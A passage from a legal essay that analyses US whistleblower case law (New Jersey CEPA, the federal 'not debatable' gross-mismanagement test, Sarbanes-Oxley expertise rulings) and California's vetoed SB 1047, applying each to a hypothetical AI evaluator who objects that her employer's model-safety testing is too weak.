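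The majority answered on procedural grounds that when an employer asks for dismissal partway through a trial, the judge may consider only the evidence from that trial. Hitesman had mentioned precautions but had not named the CDC guideline or the regulation, or offered either as evidence. His proposed jury instructions cited only the nurses' code, and his side later confirmed that he was relying on that code and the two Bridgeway documents. The majority concluded that he had chosen not to rely on the regulation.

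So the choice of sources at trial probably decided the case. The majority never said that the regulation would have failed its test, and the jury had already found Hitesman's belief reasonable on much weaker authority. He might still have lost with the regulation in evidence. He admitted that he didn't know what tests Bridgeway had run, whether the illnesses had a common cause or whether there was an epidemic, and that he and the medical director disagreed about the best approach to infection control. The precautions leave some room for such disagreement, because the right equipment depends on the expected exposure. They are far more definite than "appropriate action" but less so than the 80,000-pound limit on Bailey's trailer.

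The case does not settle whether an employee can rely on an open-ended legal standard. The trial judge's earlier opinion also cited a federal regulation that requires nursing homes to provide "the necessary care and services" for each resident's highest practicable well-being. This regulation undoubtedly governs a nursing home, but the majority did not decide whether it differentiates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, because it was outside the trial record too. The majority's reasoning suggests that an employee relying on it might struggle, since the majority required a measurable standard from laws and regulations as well as from codes. But CEPA protects a reasonable belief that the employer is violating "a law", and its text does not require that law to be precise. *Hitesman* is therefore strong authority against relying on a code or handbook that doesn't address the hazard, but much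 weaker authority against relying on a vague statute.

### Later decisions

A year later, the same court ruled in favor of employees whose job is to look for hazards. In *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), an executive responsible for evaluating product safety had objected to selling products he believed were unsafe. The company eventually followed his recommendations, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rejects Heightened Standard*, but he claimed that it dismissed him for objecting. The court refused to make such "watchdog" employees meet a stricter test than other employees. Seyfarth's *New Jersey Supreme Court* (2015) quotes the court's description of them as people whose duties include knowing or securing compliance with "a relevant standard of care", which assumes that such a standard exists.

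Steven Trzaska led a patent team at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, which had a quota of 40 patent applications for 2014. He told his superiors that his team would not file applications for products it did not believe were patentable, because doing so would violate the professional rules for patent lawyers. The company fired him. A federal appeals court considered his case under New Jersey law in *Steven J. Trzaska v. L'Oreal USA, Inc* (2017). Judge Ambro, writing for the majority, accepted that these rules probably did not regulate L'Oréal's business, but held that an employer violates public policy if it instructs or pressures an employee to disregard the professional rules that bind him.

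The ruling only allowed Trzaska to continue his lawsuit, and at that stage the court had to assume his allegations were true. Judge Chagares agreed about the professional rules but dissented on the facts. Trzaska had not identified any bad application the team had filed in his ten years there, and Chagares saw at most a policy disagreement about quotas. He cited *Hitesman* for the rule that routine workplace disputes don't qualify for protection.

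The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Meg Yatauro v. State of New Jersey* (2019) is more generous to employees in one respect. Yatauro ran a prison and reported, among other things, that a senior official had charged the paint for his own office to her prison's budget. The court upheld a jury award of $1 million over her demotion. It said she did not need to cite a law against the purchase, because reasonable people would agree that public officials should not misuse public funds. She had also passed on a complaint about a sergeant who called the prison from a nail salon to show off his influence. The court accepted that report, but not her later argument with the ethics officer over whether the sergeant had violated the state's ethics code, because that was a difference of opinion about how to apply the code. The decision is unpublished and binds only the parties, but it suggests that widespread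 agreement can make a standard certain enough to satisfy *Hitesman*, even without a precise text.

A group-home manager fared better than Hitesman in *Hussain v. Allies*. The company had fired her shortly after she raised concerns about staff training, residents' care and wages, and the Appellate Division revived her claims. Rabner Baumgart Ben-Asher & Nirenberg's *NJ Appellate Court Reinstates Whistleblower and Retaliation Claims Following Early-Stage Dismissal* connects the ruling to protection for workers who report violations of state regulations, the kind of authority that Hitesman left out of his trial.

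### An AI researcher with the same kinds of sources

None of these decisions involved AI, so they apply here only by analogy. Suppose the researcher with the ten-attempt test works in New Jersey, and no law or regulation tells her employer how to test its models. She is not a health professional, so she cannot use the patient-care clause, which expressly mentions professional codes. She has to show that some other document expresses a clear mandate of public policy.

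She might first cite a code of ethics that requires computing professionals to avoid harm and report dangers. This would probably fail for the same reasons as the nurses' code, since it binds her rather than the company and provides no way to determine whether ten attempts are too few. Trzaska's argument could help if her manager ordered her to sign a statement that the testing was thorough, she believed it wasn't, and the code forbade false statements. Her position would still be weaker than his. A patent lawyer who breaks the professional rules can lose the right to practice, and the patent office's version of those rules is federal regulation. A voluntary code for AI researchers would not be federal regulation, and breaking it would not take away her right to practice.

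The company might promise in its AI principles to "test rigorously for severe risks before release". That promise at least concerns the company's own conduct, but like Bridgeway's handbook, it does not define an adequate test. A more detailed internal protocol might contain the fifty-attempt rule, but precision alone would not make a private promise public policy. The protocol would also need a connection to law, as the metalwork teacher's guide had, or a statute that requires developers to follow the documents they write, as California's SB 53 does.

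A published technical standard with the same fifty-attempt rule looks more promising. The company would argue that the standard is voluntary and that experts disagree with it. She could cite *Mehlman*, where the court counted an industry guideline, but it did so alongside regulations on the same hazard. If the technical standard stood alone, she would have to show nearly as much agreement on it as there is that officials should not misuse public money, and evaluators who split forty to sixty over her test do not agree that much. If a regulation incorporated the standard, as New Jersey's did with the CDC guidance, she would have the kind of legal basis that Hitesman could have used. She would not need to have known about the regulation when she sent her email, but her lawyer would have to put it into evidence at trial.

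A researcher's protection could also depend on where she sends her complaint. The New Jersey Supreme Court observed in a footnote that CEPA's public policy clause covers objections and refusals, but that the separate clause on reports to public bodies has no equivalent public policy provision. Neither side had raised the issue. If the footnote is right, a researcher who relies on public policy could be protected when she objects to her manager but not when she takes the same complaint to a regulator.

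## An Air Force education specialist and the "not debatable" test

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects US federal employees who report lawbreaking, as well as those who report gross mismanagement, grossly wasteful spending, abuse of authority, or serious, specific dangers to the public. An employee who thinks her agency has adopted a lawful but terrible policy can therefore seek protection under the Act for criticizing it. John White, a civilian Air Force employee, did this in 1992. His case produced the "not debatable" test, under which criticism of a lawful policy counts as a report of gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not dispute that the policy was an error.

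### White's complaint

White ran the off-duty education programs at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where colleges taught courses under agreements with the base. In 1991 and early 1992, Air Force officials were drawing up the Bright Flag Quality Education System, a set of standards for those colleges. The standards covered teachers' qualifications, classroom hours, placement tests, libraries, compatible computer systems and statistics on how well the courses worked, according to *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit opinion that ended his case.

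Colleges began complaining to White in September 1991 that the standards duplicated the work of regional accreditors, made little academic sense and cost too much. They also objected that the Air Force had rushed the standards through without consulting them properly or comparing costs with benefits. White passed these complaints on in February 1992, but nothing happened. In May he repeated them at a meeting of colleges and Air Force officials, and warned that some colleges were threatening to leave, which would deprive lower-ranking airmen of their chance to study. On June 1 the Air Force moved him to an administrative job outside education for 120 days, at the same pay, because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the new standards.

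Since the Air Force had largely admitted why it moved White, the case depended on whether his criticism was a protected disclosure. An administrative judge ruled against him in 1992. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, reversed that ruling in 1994, and White won three more times by 1998. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most MSPB decisions, reversed in 1999. An administrative judge then ruled for White again, but the MSPB ruled against him in 2003. The Federal Circuit upheld that ruling in December 2004, more than twelve years after the meeting, so White lost the case despite winning five of the nine decisions.

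### From a disinterested observer to an undebatable error

In 1998 the MSPB held that White's belief was reasonable because he knew the program well and other employees in similar positions agreed with him. Chief Judge Mayer rejected that approach in the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). He asked instead whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. Colleagues' agreement may be relevant, but it isn't enough, because colleagues can share a bias or an interest.

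Mayer added that the Act is not "a weapon in arguments over policy" and that any review should begin by presuming that officials acted properly. Only "irrefragable proof", or irrefutable proof, would overcome that presumption. Read literally, this required an employee to prove misconduct conclusively to show that she had reasonably suspected it. The MSPB declined to apply the requirement when the case came back, and by 2004 the government had stopped defending it.

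The government argued in 2004 that criticism of a lawful policy could be protected only if the policy grossly wasted money. Judge Dyk, writing for the court, disagreed. But he noted that Congress had deliberately replaced "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement" in 1989, so an ordinary difference of opinion could not qualify. He held that the agency's error must be "not debatable among reasonable people" and that the matter must also be significant.

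The 1999 and 2004 tests fit together awkwardly. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, but it must be a belief that the policy cannot reasonably be defended. She can hardly hold that belief reasonably if she knows, or could easily find out, that sensible experts defend the policy.

Dyk did try to keep the test from excluding every complaint. A policy isn't debatable merely because somebody once thought it was a good idea, since "not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person". A policy that made sense when an agency adopted it may survive through inertia, or because nobody wants to admit that it has stopped working, and the Act protects employees who point this out. They don't have to show that everyone agrees with them. An agency also can't defeat a report by citing supporting information that the employee could not reasonably have obtained. Dyk also cited a Ninth Circuit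 case about an allegation that the Internal Revenue Service had processed a large fraudulent refund for a wealthy taxpayer under highly irregular circumstances. The MSPB had called this a normal disagreement between managers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that description.

### The letters, the revisions and the 1995 report

White relied on three pieces of evidence. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the program, and nothing showed what the others thought. He could demonstrate agreement only among local colleges. The 13 institutions also had different objections. The University of Nevada complained about having to duplicate its library on a base near its campus, while the University of Phoenix complained about the cost of evaluation and its overlap with accreditation.

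Thirteen out of fifty is about a quarter. The Federal Circuit wanted "broad agreement" but did not say what share would have been enough, nor did it concede that the colleges' opinions were the only ones that mattered. An employee at one base could learn what the nearby colleges thought by doing his job, but he would have had to conduct a survey to learn whether the whole field agreed with them.

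White also pointed out that the Air Force repeatedly revised the standards after he spoke and had abolished them by 1996. The court answered that a program's merits may be debatable even on the day it ends. That is true, but it means an employee gets very little credit for criticism that later proves right.

The third piece of evidence was a 1995 Air Force report, which found the benefits of the standards "insignificant" compared with the extra work and cost. It came three years too late, because the court would consider later reports only as evidence of the information available to White in May 1992. The report's author also testified that there was plenty of evidence that reasonable education experts could disagree about the program. At oral argument, White's lawyer admitted that reasonable people could disagree and that White would lose under a "debatable" standard.

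### Footnote 2

In a footnote, Dyk limited the "not debatable" test to lawful policies. The test does not apply when an employee alleges a violation of a statute or regulation. In that case, he wrote, "there may be a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred" even though whether one actually occurred is debatable.

So expert disagreement has a very different effect once the employee has a legal basis. Suppose the researcher with the ten-attempt test works for a federal agency that evaluates AI models, and its official protocol allows ten attempts without tools. Forty of a hundred experienced evaluators think the protocol is a serious mistake, and sixty would defend it. If no law governs the protocol, her report of gross mismanagement fails, because the sixty show that the matter is debatable. But if a regulation requires the agency to test models "adequately", she can report a breach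 of the regulation, and she needs to show only that a disinterested observer could conclude that ten attempts were inadequate. The forty evaluators who object to the protocol are good evidence of that.

Footnote 2 refers to statutes and regulations without requiring them to be precise, and vague wording is one of the main reasons a violation can be debatable. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the footnote covers vaguely worded rules, although it doesn't mention them. But White had not alleged any breach of law, so the court didn't need the footnote to decide his case, and a later court could treat it as a passing remark. The footnote removes the requirement that the error be beyond debate, but the employee still needs an objectively reasonable belief. A judge may find a belief about a vague regulation unreasonable, as happened to the driver in *Calhoun* who wanted to inspect his truck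 by hand.

White might have had a stronger case under a procedural rule. He had complained that the Air Force adopted its standards without giving the colleges enough notice or doing a cost-benefit analysis. If a regulation had required either step, he could have reported a breach without having to persuade anyone that the standards were academically unsound.

### Reports of danger

Teresa Chambers became chief of the US Park Police in 2002. After the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force, she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer how that would affect it. Her agency put her on leave and later removed her. The MSPB treated her warnings about public safety as a policy disagreement and rejected them under the "not debatable" test.

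In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), Judge Prost held that the MSPB had used the wrong test. The Act lists gross mismanagement and danger separately, and *White* concerned only mismanagement. A management decision about how to divide a police budget can still create a danger, and an employee can report that danger without showing that the decision was indefensible. The court upheld four misconduct charges against Chambers and sent her whistleblower claim back to the MSPB.

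The danger must be "substantial and specific", which Prost said depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur, and how bad it would be. She also repeated a contrast that a Senate committee drew in 1978. The law doesn't protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says the agency isn't doing enough for the environment, but it does protect a nuclear engineer who says a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. Mayer dissented in part because he thought Chambers's warnings about unidentified criminals were too speculative. He compared them with those of a clothing designer who had reported that soldiers faced mines far more powerful than his body armor was supposed to withstand. But he agreed that the "not debatable" test doesn't apply to danger cases. If a legitimate policy creates a substantial and specific danger, he wrote, employees may disclose it.

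These criteria matter for AI because the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses similar wording about danger. An employee who has seen a model give effective help with a bioweapon can describe the harm in detail. The criteria are harder to apply to the researcher with the ten-attempt test. Like the nuclear engineer, she says a particular safeguard on a particular system is inadequate. But a reactor without enough cooling is dangerous in itself, whereas a weak test only leaves people ignorant of whether the model is dangerous. An employer would call her fear speculative, with some justification.

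### What Congress changed in 2012

Managers worried that a broader whistleblower law would protect anyone who disagreed with a supervisor. The Senior Executives Association raised this concern at a 2003 hearing, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012). Congress responded in section 102 of the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*. The section excludes communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a substantial and specific danger, or another listed wrong. The exclusion removes less protection than it appears to, because a report already had to concern one of those wrongs to be protected.

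Congress also wrote the disinterested observer test into the statute and replaced "irrefragable proof" with "substantial evidence", which is a fairly low standard. Another section covers efforts to distort or suppress research, analysis or technical information. A government scientist whose manager deletes the worst results from a model evaluation could rely on that section, but only if she reasonably believes the deletion is, or will cause, one of the listed wrongs.

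The Act does not mention the "not debatable" test, although the Senate committee disliked its wording. In a footnote, the committee warned that the test "could cause confusion" because a court might read it to require proof that the misconduct had actually occurred. It preferred the MSPB's older definition of gross mismanagement, an action or inaction that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to accomplish its mission. The administrative judge who ruled for White after the 1999 decision had used almost the same words, finding a substantial risk that the colleges would leave, which would have significantly harmed the Air Force's education mission. White might well have won under the committee's preferred definition.

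Courts have kept the test anyway. In the Federal Circuit's *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board* (2017), a computer specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration had complained that it reassigned about 700 employees without open competition. The court quoted both definitions and saw his complaint as at most a disagreement with the agency. He could not rely on footnote 2 because he had alleged only in general terms that the reassignments were improper, and the agency had the authority to make them. The Federal Circuit (2025) quoted the test again. It also restated the disinterested observer test with "would reasonably conclude" instead of Congress's "could", a small change that would hurt employees if courts took it seriously.

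The test may also apply to employees of private AI companies. A separate federal statute protects contractors' and grantees' employees who report "gross mismanagement of a Federal contract or grant", and the Department of Energy (2026) found an employee entitled to relief under it after his employer dismissed him over protected disclosures. If courts read "gross mismanagement" as they do for civil servants, an employee who criticizes how her company runs a federal AI contract would have to show that the company's error was not debatable.

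### California's version of the test

California courts borrowed the test, but they also adopted footnote 2. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012). Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a dean, told her superiors that several of the college's practices were illegal, including letting students register while they owed fees and dropping citizenship and residency questions from application forms. Her supervisor reprimanded her for seeking a legal opinion and for trying to cast herself "in the role of a whistleblower". The college later removed her as dean and made her a counselor. At trial, the two sides' legal experts disagreed about what the law required on both fees and residency.

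The trial judge told the jurors that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not protected, and they found against her. The Court of Appeal accepted that federal decisions could guide California judges, but it ruled that this instruction was wrong because it lacked a qualification. The limit applies to a complaint that a policy is unwise or wasteful, but not when the employee reasonably believes that the policy breaks the law, even if she also thinks it unwise. Otherwise, the court wrote, the limit would "eviscerate the reasonable belief standard" in many cases. The court ordered a new trial, partly because of this error.

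Mize-Kurzman also sued under an education statute that protects reports of waste and gross misconduct, so the limit still mattered in her case. It hardly matters under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers only breaches of law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, includes optional wording that a report of a merely unwise or wasteful policy is not protected. A private-sector researcher in California is therefore worse off than White in one respect, because section 1102.5 does not protect her criticism of her employer's lawful test even if nobody could reasonably defend that test.

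When she does have a legal basis, disagreement can help her. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company*, a federal appeals court applying section 1102.5 repeated that a jury should decide whether a belief was reasonable unless there is "no room for a reasonable difference of opinion". Boeing still won without a trial. This leniency also covers only disclosures. According to the Judicial Council's directions, an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show, as the truck drivers had to, that the activity would actually have broken the law, and the judge decides whether it would.

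### Fields without consensus

There is a good case for the "not debatable" test. White was responsible for the education programs on his base, and he had spent months arguing against standards that he would have to apply there. A commander could reasonably want somebody else in the job. The usual defense, that the employer would have done the same without the disclosure, doesn't help when the employee's opposition to a policy is the reason for moving him. If all policy criticism were protected, anyone who lost an argument over policy could become very difficult to reassign. Judges would also have to decide policy questions, such as whether colleges on air bases need compatible computers.

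But the test measures agreement among experts, which is a poor guide to whether a warning is worth hearing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an evaluation missed a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, while most of her colleagues put the chance much lower. Their disagreement is reasonable, so the error is debatable, yet a regulator would badly want to know about it. White's case involved nothing so serious, and the Air Force could drop its standards after a few years without lasting damage. The test doesn't account for that difference unless the employee can show a danger specific enough to satisfy *Chambers*.

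The "not debatable" test is also hardest on employees in young fields. Experts in AI evaluation still disagree about how many attempts and which tools a fair evaluation requires, and by the time they agree, a warning may tell them little that they don't already know. An employer can also add to the disagreement. The MSPB counted it against White that outside education experts had helped to design the standards, and an AI developer could easily find a respected consultant to endorse its test protocol. The endorsement would count only if the researcher knew of it or could readily have found it, but the developer could meet that condition by sending her the consultant's report before she complained.

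Adding "gross mismanagement" to an AI whistleblower law would therefore barely help this researcher, because she would have to show that most of the sixty evaluators who accept ten attempts are being unreasonable. A vaguely worded duty to test adequately would help her more, as long as courts follow footnote 2 and treat the views of the other forty as evidence that her belief was reasonable.

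## Accountants under securities law and the effect of expertise

Under the reasonable belief test, an employee's belief must be one that a reasonable person in the same position could have held, and if the employee is an expert, that person is an expert too. Accountants have been held to this standard under the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

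Section 806 of the Act forbids publicly traded companies from punishing an employee for reporting conduct that she "reasonably believes" violates the federal statutes on mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, Congress or her supervisor. Her retaliation claim follows the same process through the Labor Department as a truck driver's.

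Some accounting requirements are very specific. For example, a rule may bar a company from counting a sale as revenue until it delivers the goods. But securities law also requires a company to have internal controls, the routine checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. These controls must give "reasonable assurances" that the accounts are reliable, which is an open-ended standard. It doesn't specify how many people must approve a payment or how quickly a company must repair faulty accounting software.

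### Four complaints at a funeral company

The Fifth Circuit's *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008) concerned three employees of Stewart Enterprises, which owned funeral homes and cemeteries. Patricia Allen and Dana Breaux were liaisons between the regional divisions and the central accounting office. Laura Waldon ran the administration of one division and was a certified public accountant.

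All three complained that the company's computer system miscalculated interest when customers paid their installments early, so that some customers were probably paying too much. They also complained that refunds took four to six weeks, although Texas law allowed 15 days and Missouri law 30. Allen and Breaux objected to bills that showed a balance of zero when an insurer still owed part of the price. Only Waldon raised the fourth problem, that the company seemed to be counting revenue too early.

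Allen and Breaux lost their jobs in December 2003, when the company cut about 300 positions. Waldon left soon afterwards, on terms that she and the company disputed. After a six-day hearing, an administrative law judge decided that none of the complaints was a protected disclosure. The Review Board agreed, and so did the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Waldon had the most specific legal basis. In December 1999, SEC staff had told companies in a bulletin, SAB-101, not to record revenue from merchandise before delivering it. A staff bulletin does not have the force of law, but the court accepted that breaching one could amount to breaching the SEC rules it helps companies apply. Waldon had seen internal statements for her division that did not follow the bulletin, and she worried that the company was overstating its profit.

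SAB-101 applies only to financial statements that a company files with the SEC. The statements Waldon had seen were working documents for managers, and she testified that she knew they didn't have to comply. A company witness said Stewart had been making the necessary adjustments in its filings since fiscal year 2001. Waldon also suspected the filings were wrong, but they were public, and the court pointed out that an accounting expert could have read them and told her supervisors what she found.

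The court measured Waldon's belief against that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances "with the same training and experience". Because she was an accounting expert, that person would have known what SAB-101 covered. The court expressly left open whether the same complaint would have been protected if a layperson had made it. Contreras, the California worker with a tenth-grade education, won even though he had misread the Equal Pay Act. Waldon could hardly claim a similar mistake, because the bulletin's scope was clear and she had admitted that she understood it.

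Her admission that the bulletin didn't apply probably hurt her case more than her license did, since a layperson who knew the same thing would also have struggled. The court's remark about the public filings could matter more to other experts, because it suggests that an expert who can easily check a suspicion should do so before reporting it.

The standard of review also hurt her. The Fifth Circuit thought that reasonable minds could disagree about whether her belief was reasonable, so it refused to reconsider the judge's finding. The same disagreement that can get an employee a hearing becomes a reason to uphold the decision if she loses.

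### Internal controls

The employees tied their other complaints to the last category on the list, fraud against shareholders. The court held that they had to reasonably believe the company intended to deceive. They knew the computer error was unintentional. Stewart had also made fixing the software a goal in its strategic plan and paid for a conference where Allen and Breaux openly discussed the problem, which suggested that it wasn't hiding a fraud. The refund deadlines were specific rules, but they were state law, and the administrative law judge and the Review Board held that the Act doesn't protect reports of state violations. The Fifth Circuit did not decide that point because it found no intent to deceive over the refunds either.

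The employees did not allege that these problems broke any particular SEC rule. A claim about internal controls might have suited them better, because a company can have inadequate controls without meaning to deceive anyone, and Stewart had discovered in late 2000 that its software was getting customers' balances wrong. Stewart could have pointed out that its staff were recalculating the affected accounts by hand, which the court itself described as an internal control. Two competent accountants could easily disagree about whether recalculation by hand gives "reasonable assurances" when the office doing it is weeks behind.

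The employee fared better in *Morefield v. Exelon Services*, an early decision on internal controls that Richard Moberly describes in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). The employee had reported fraud amounting to 0.0001% of the parent company's revenues, and the company argued that so small a sum was not material, meaning that it wouldn't matter to investors. The administrative law judge replied in January 2004 that even a small manipulation, if it was contrary to a regulatory standard, might reveal "flaws in the internal controls", and that a report of it could therefore be protected.

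Waldon's employer could point to a sentence in SAB-101 that put her documents outside its scope. Exelon, the employer in *Morefield*, had no such sentence, because a weakness in a company's controls can show up anywhere in its books. That is a real advantage of the standard, but the employee in *Morefield* had reported manipulation, which no accountant would defend. The decision helps much less when an employee thinks her company's honest checks are too weak, which is the complaint most like the AI researcher's about her ten-attempt test.

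### "Definitively and specifically"

The court in *Allen* also required a complaint to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the six kinds of law. Those words are not in the Act. The Review Board had adopted them in a 2006 decision, *Platone v. FLYi*. According to Littler, an employment law firm, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits applied them too.

Labor Department officials were already reading the list strictly before *Platone*. Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, collected all 470 OSHA decisions on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints filed up to July 2005 and all 236 decisions by administrative law judges up to June 2006. He and a small team coded the reasons given. Where OSHA ruled for the employer and gave an identifiable reason, it said in 18.2% of cases that the employee's activity was not of a protected kind, and in 5.6% that she had no reasonable belief in a violation.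 Among the judges' rulings for employers, the figures were 24.1% and 14.5%. The two reasons can overlap, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

Employees who named a specific offense did better on this point. By Moberly's coding, none of the 20 reports that judges rejected as the wrong kind alleged mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. Three-quarters of them included some allegation outside the Act's categories, compared with about half of all the cases before judges. But Moberly worked from the judges' descriptions of the complaints, and a judge who is about to reject a complaint may describe it vaguely.

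By the end of June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), an investigative news organization. The dismissals cover claims that failed for any reason, such as a missed deadline, so they don't measure how many reports were unprotected.

The Administrative Review Board changed course in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Parexel tested drugs for manufacturers at a hospital in Baltimore. Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, said that four patients' charts in a study for AstraZeneca lacked the times of their cognitive tests. When she pointed this out, a colleague filled in the current time. Neuschafer and Kathy Sylvester, a manager responsible for the accuracy of data, both reported the false entries. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer that they were "no big deal". Parexel fired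 both women in 2006 and told Sylvester that she was "not a team player".

An administrative law judge dismissed their claims without a hearing, partly because their reports had not mentioned fraud, shareholders, securities or the Act. This omission was unsurprising, since they were talking to their managers about patients' charts.

The Board traced the phrase "definitively and specifically" to court decisions on a nuclear safety statute. The statute had a vague clause protecting any action that carried out its purposes, and courts had added the phrase to limit the clause to nuclear safety. Sarbanes-Oxley names the laws it covers, so the Board saw no reason to apply the phrase and called the test "inappropriate". An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct violates a listed law, and she doesn't have to explain that belief to her employer. She can report a violation that hasn't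 happened yet if she reasonably thinks it likely. She also doesn't have to show the elements of fraud, such as intent, materiality or a loss to investors, though the Board did not rule out rejecting complaints about trivial matters.

Neuschafer and Sylvester still needed a connection to a listed law, and the drug-testing standards they thought their colleagues had broken were not on the list. They pointed out that Parexel had told its shareholders it strictly followed those standards, and they said it had sent out the false data by mail and over the internet, presenting it as accurate. An AI researcher at a publicly traded developer could try the same argument if the company had assured investors that it tested its models rigorously. She would have to reasonably believe that the assurance was fraudulent, and believing only that the test was weak would fall well short of that.

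The decision only sent the case back for further hearings, and the Board had assumed that the women's account was true. Two of the four members wrote separately that they would have abandoned the old test, and that the opinion had not settled whether it survived in some form. Even so, when the Eighth Circuit considered *Sylvester*, it observed that no court had rejected the decision and that three other appeals courts had deferred to it, according to Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm.

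### Expertise after *Sylvester*

The Administrative Review Board kept the comparison with someone of the same training and experience, and another financial expert lost under it in 2019. Kevin Wallace was a vice president at the oil refiner Tesoro, later called Andeavor. Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment on SOX Whistleblower Claim* explains that he had to investigate the company's financial performance and was one of the people who certified its financial statements internally. He concluded that Tesoro was booking taxes as revenue in some of its internal reporting, and told his supervisor in February 2010. The company fired him the next month.

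A trial judge threw out Wallace's claim at the start, but the Fifth Circuit revived part of it in 2015. According to 600 Camp's *The building blocks of pleading SOX*, the court said that Wallace's level of expertise, and how this "should weigh against him", were factual questions that a court couldn't settle from the complaint alone. After both sides had produced their evidence, the Fifth Circuit (2019) held that he had no objectively reasonable belief that the company was breaking SEC reporting requirements. The court relied on his training in business and accounting and his knowledge of SEC reporting, according to JD Supra. Like Waldon, Wallace had used internal figures to draw a conclusion about what the company told the SEC.

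### The researcher as an expert

None of these cases concerned AI, but the same comparison would probably apply to an AI researcher under any law with a reasonable belief test. Suppose a regulation requires fifty attempts in the final test before a model's release. A researcher finds a log with ten attempts and reports a breach, but the log came from an early version that the company meant to train further and test again. If she knew that, she is in Waldon's position, and the rule's precision weakens her claim. If she didn't know, the company will say that an experienced evaluator would have checked the release schedule first. Her best reply is that Stewart's filings were public, whereas a developer may show its release plans to only a few people.

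A new employee from the communications department who found the same log and sent the same email might be protected. This difference makes some sense, because an expert can avoid the mistake more easily. But communications staff rarely read test logs. Evaluators are the most likely to notice a weak test, yet they have the least legal room for error when they report an early suspicion. That fits badly with the Board's view in *Sylvester* that the Act should help to stop fraud in its earliest stages.

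Her training helps her more under a duty to take reasonable care. She can explain why ten attempts without tools may miss what a patient misuser would find, and a judge has good reason to listen. A manager who has never run an evaluation can't show that her belief was unreasonable by saying the test looked fine to him, because the law compares her with other evaluators. If she were a software engineer with no background in biology, the law would compare her with other such engineers, and a bigger mistake about pathogens could still be reasonable. But her opinion would also be weaker evidence that the test was flawed.

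The company will respond with its own evaluator, one of the sixty of the hundred who would defend the ten-attempt test. That expert can testify that the test was a sensible first screen and that anyone with the researcher's experience would know this. The testimony shouldn't be enough to make her belief unreasonable, because unlike White, she doesn't have to show an error beyond debate, and a reasonable expert could still agree with the other forty. After a full hearing, though, a judge may find the company's expert more convincing and hold that her belief was unreasonable. An appeals court may then let that finding stand because the evidence would support either view, as happened to Waldon.

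The researcher can reduce that risk through what she writes at the time. *Sylvester* does not require her to explain her reasons, but the Board noted that an employee's communications can be evidence that her belief was reasonable. Waldon had asked general questions about compliance but never about the two previous years. The researcher would do better to name the model and the planned release, say which logs she has checked, and explain why ten attempts are too few to support the company's conclusion.

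## Reasonable care in California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047

So far, the researcher with the ten-attempt test has had to look elsewhere for a legal basis because no safety law applied to her employer. Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener and passed by California's legislature in August 2024, would have been such a law. It would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so no court applied it. The bill is still worth studying closely because it combined an open-ended standard with specific rules and protected employees who reported breaches of either.

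### What the bill required

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

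SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care at several stages. Before training a model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol's protections, if they worked, had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure that evaluated that risk with reasonable care. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

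Other duties were much more specific. The developer had to be able to shut its models down promptly. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, follow the protocol as written, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

An employee could prove a breach of most of these duties from documents or their absence. The 72-hour deadline is less definite, because an event counted as an incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. A company could hardly deny that the risk had increased if a thief copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but if a model did something unrequested during a test, the company could argue that the risk hadn't increased and the deadline didn't apply.

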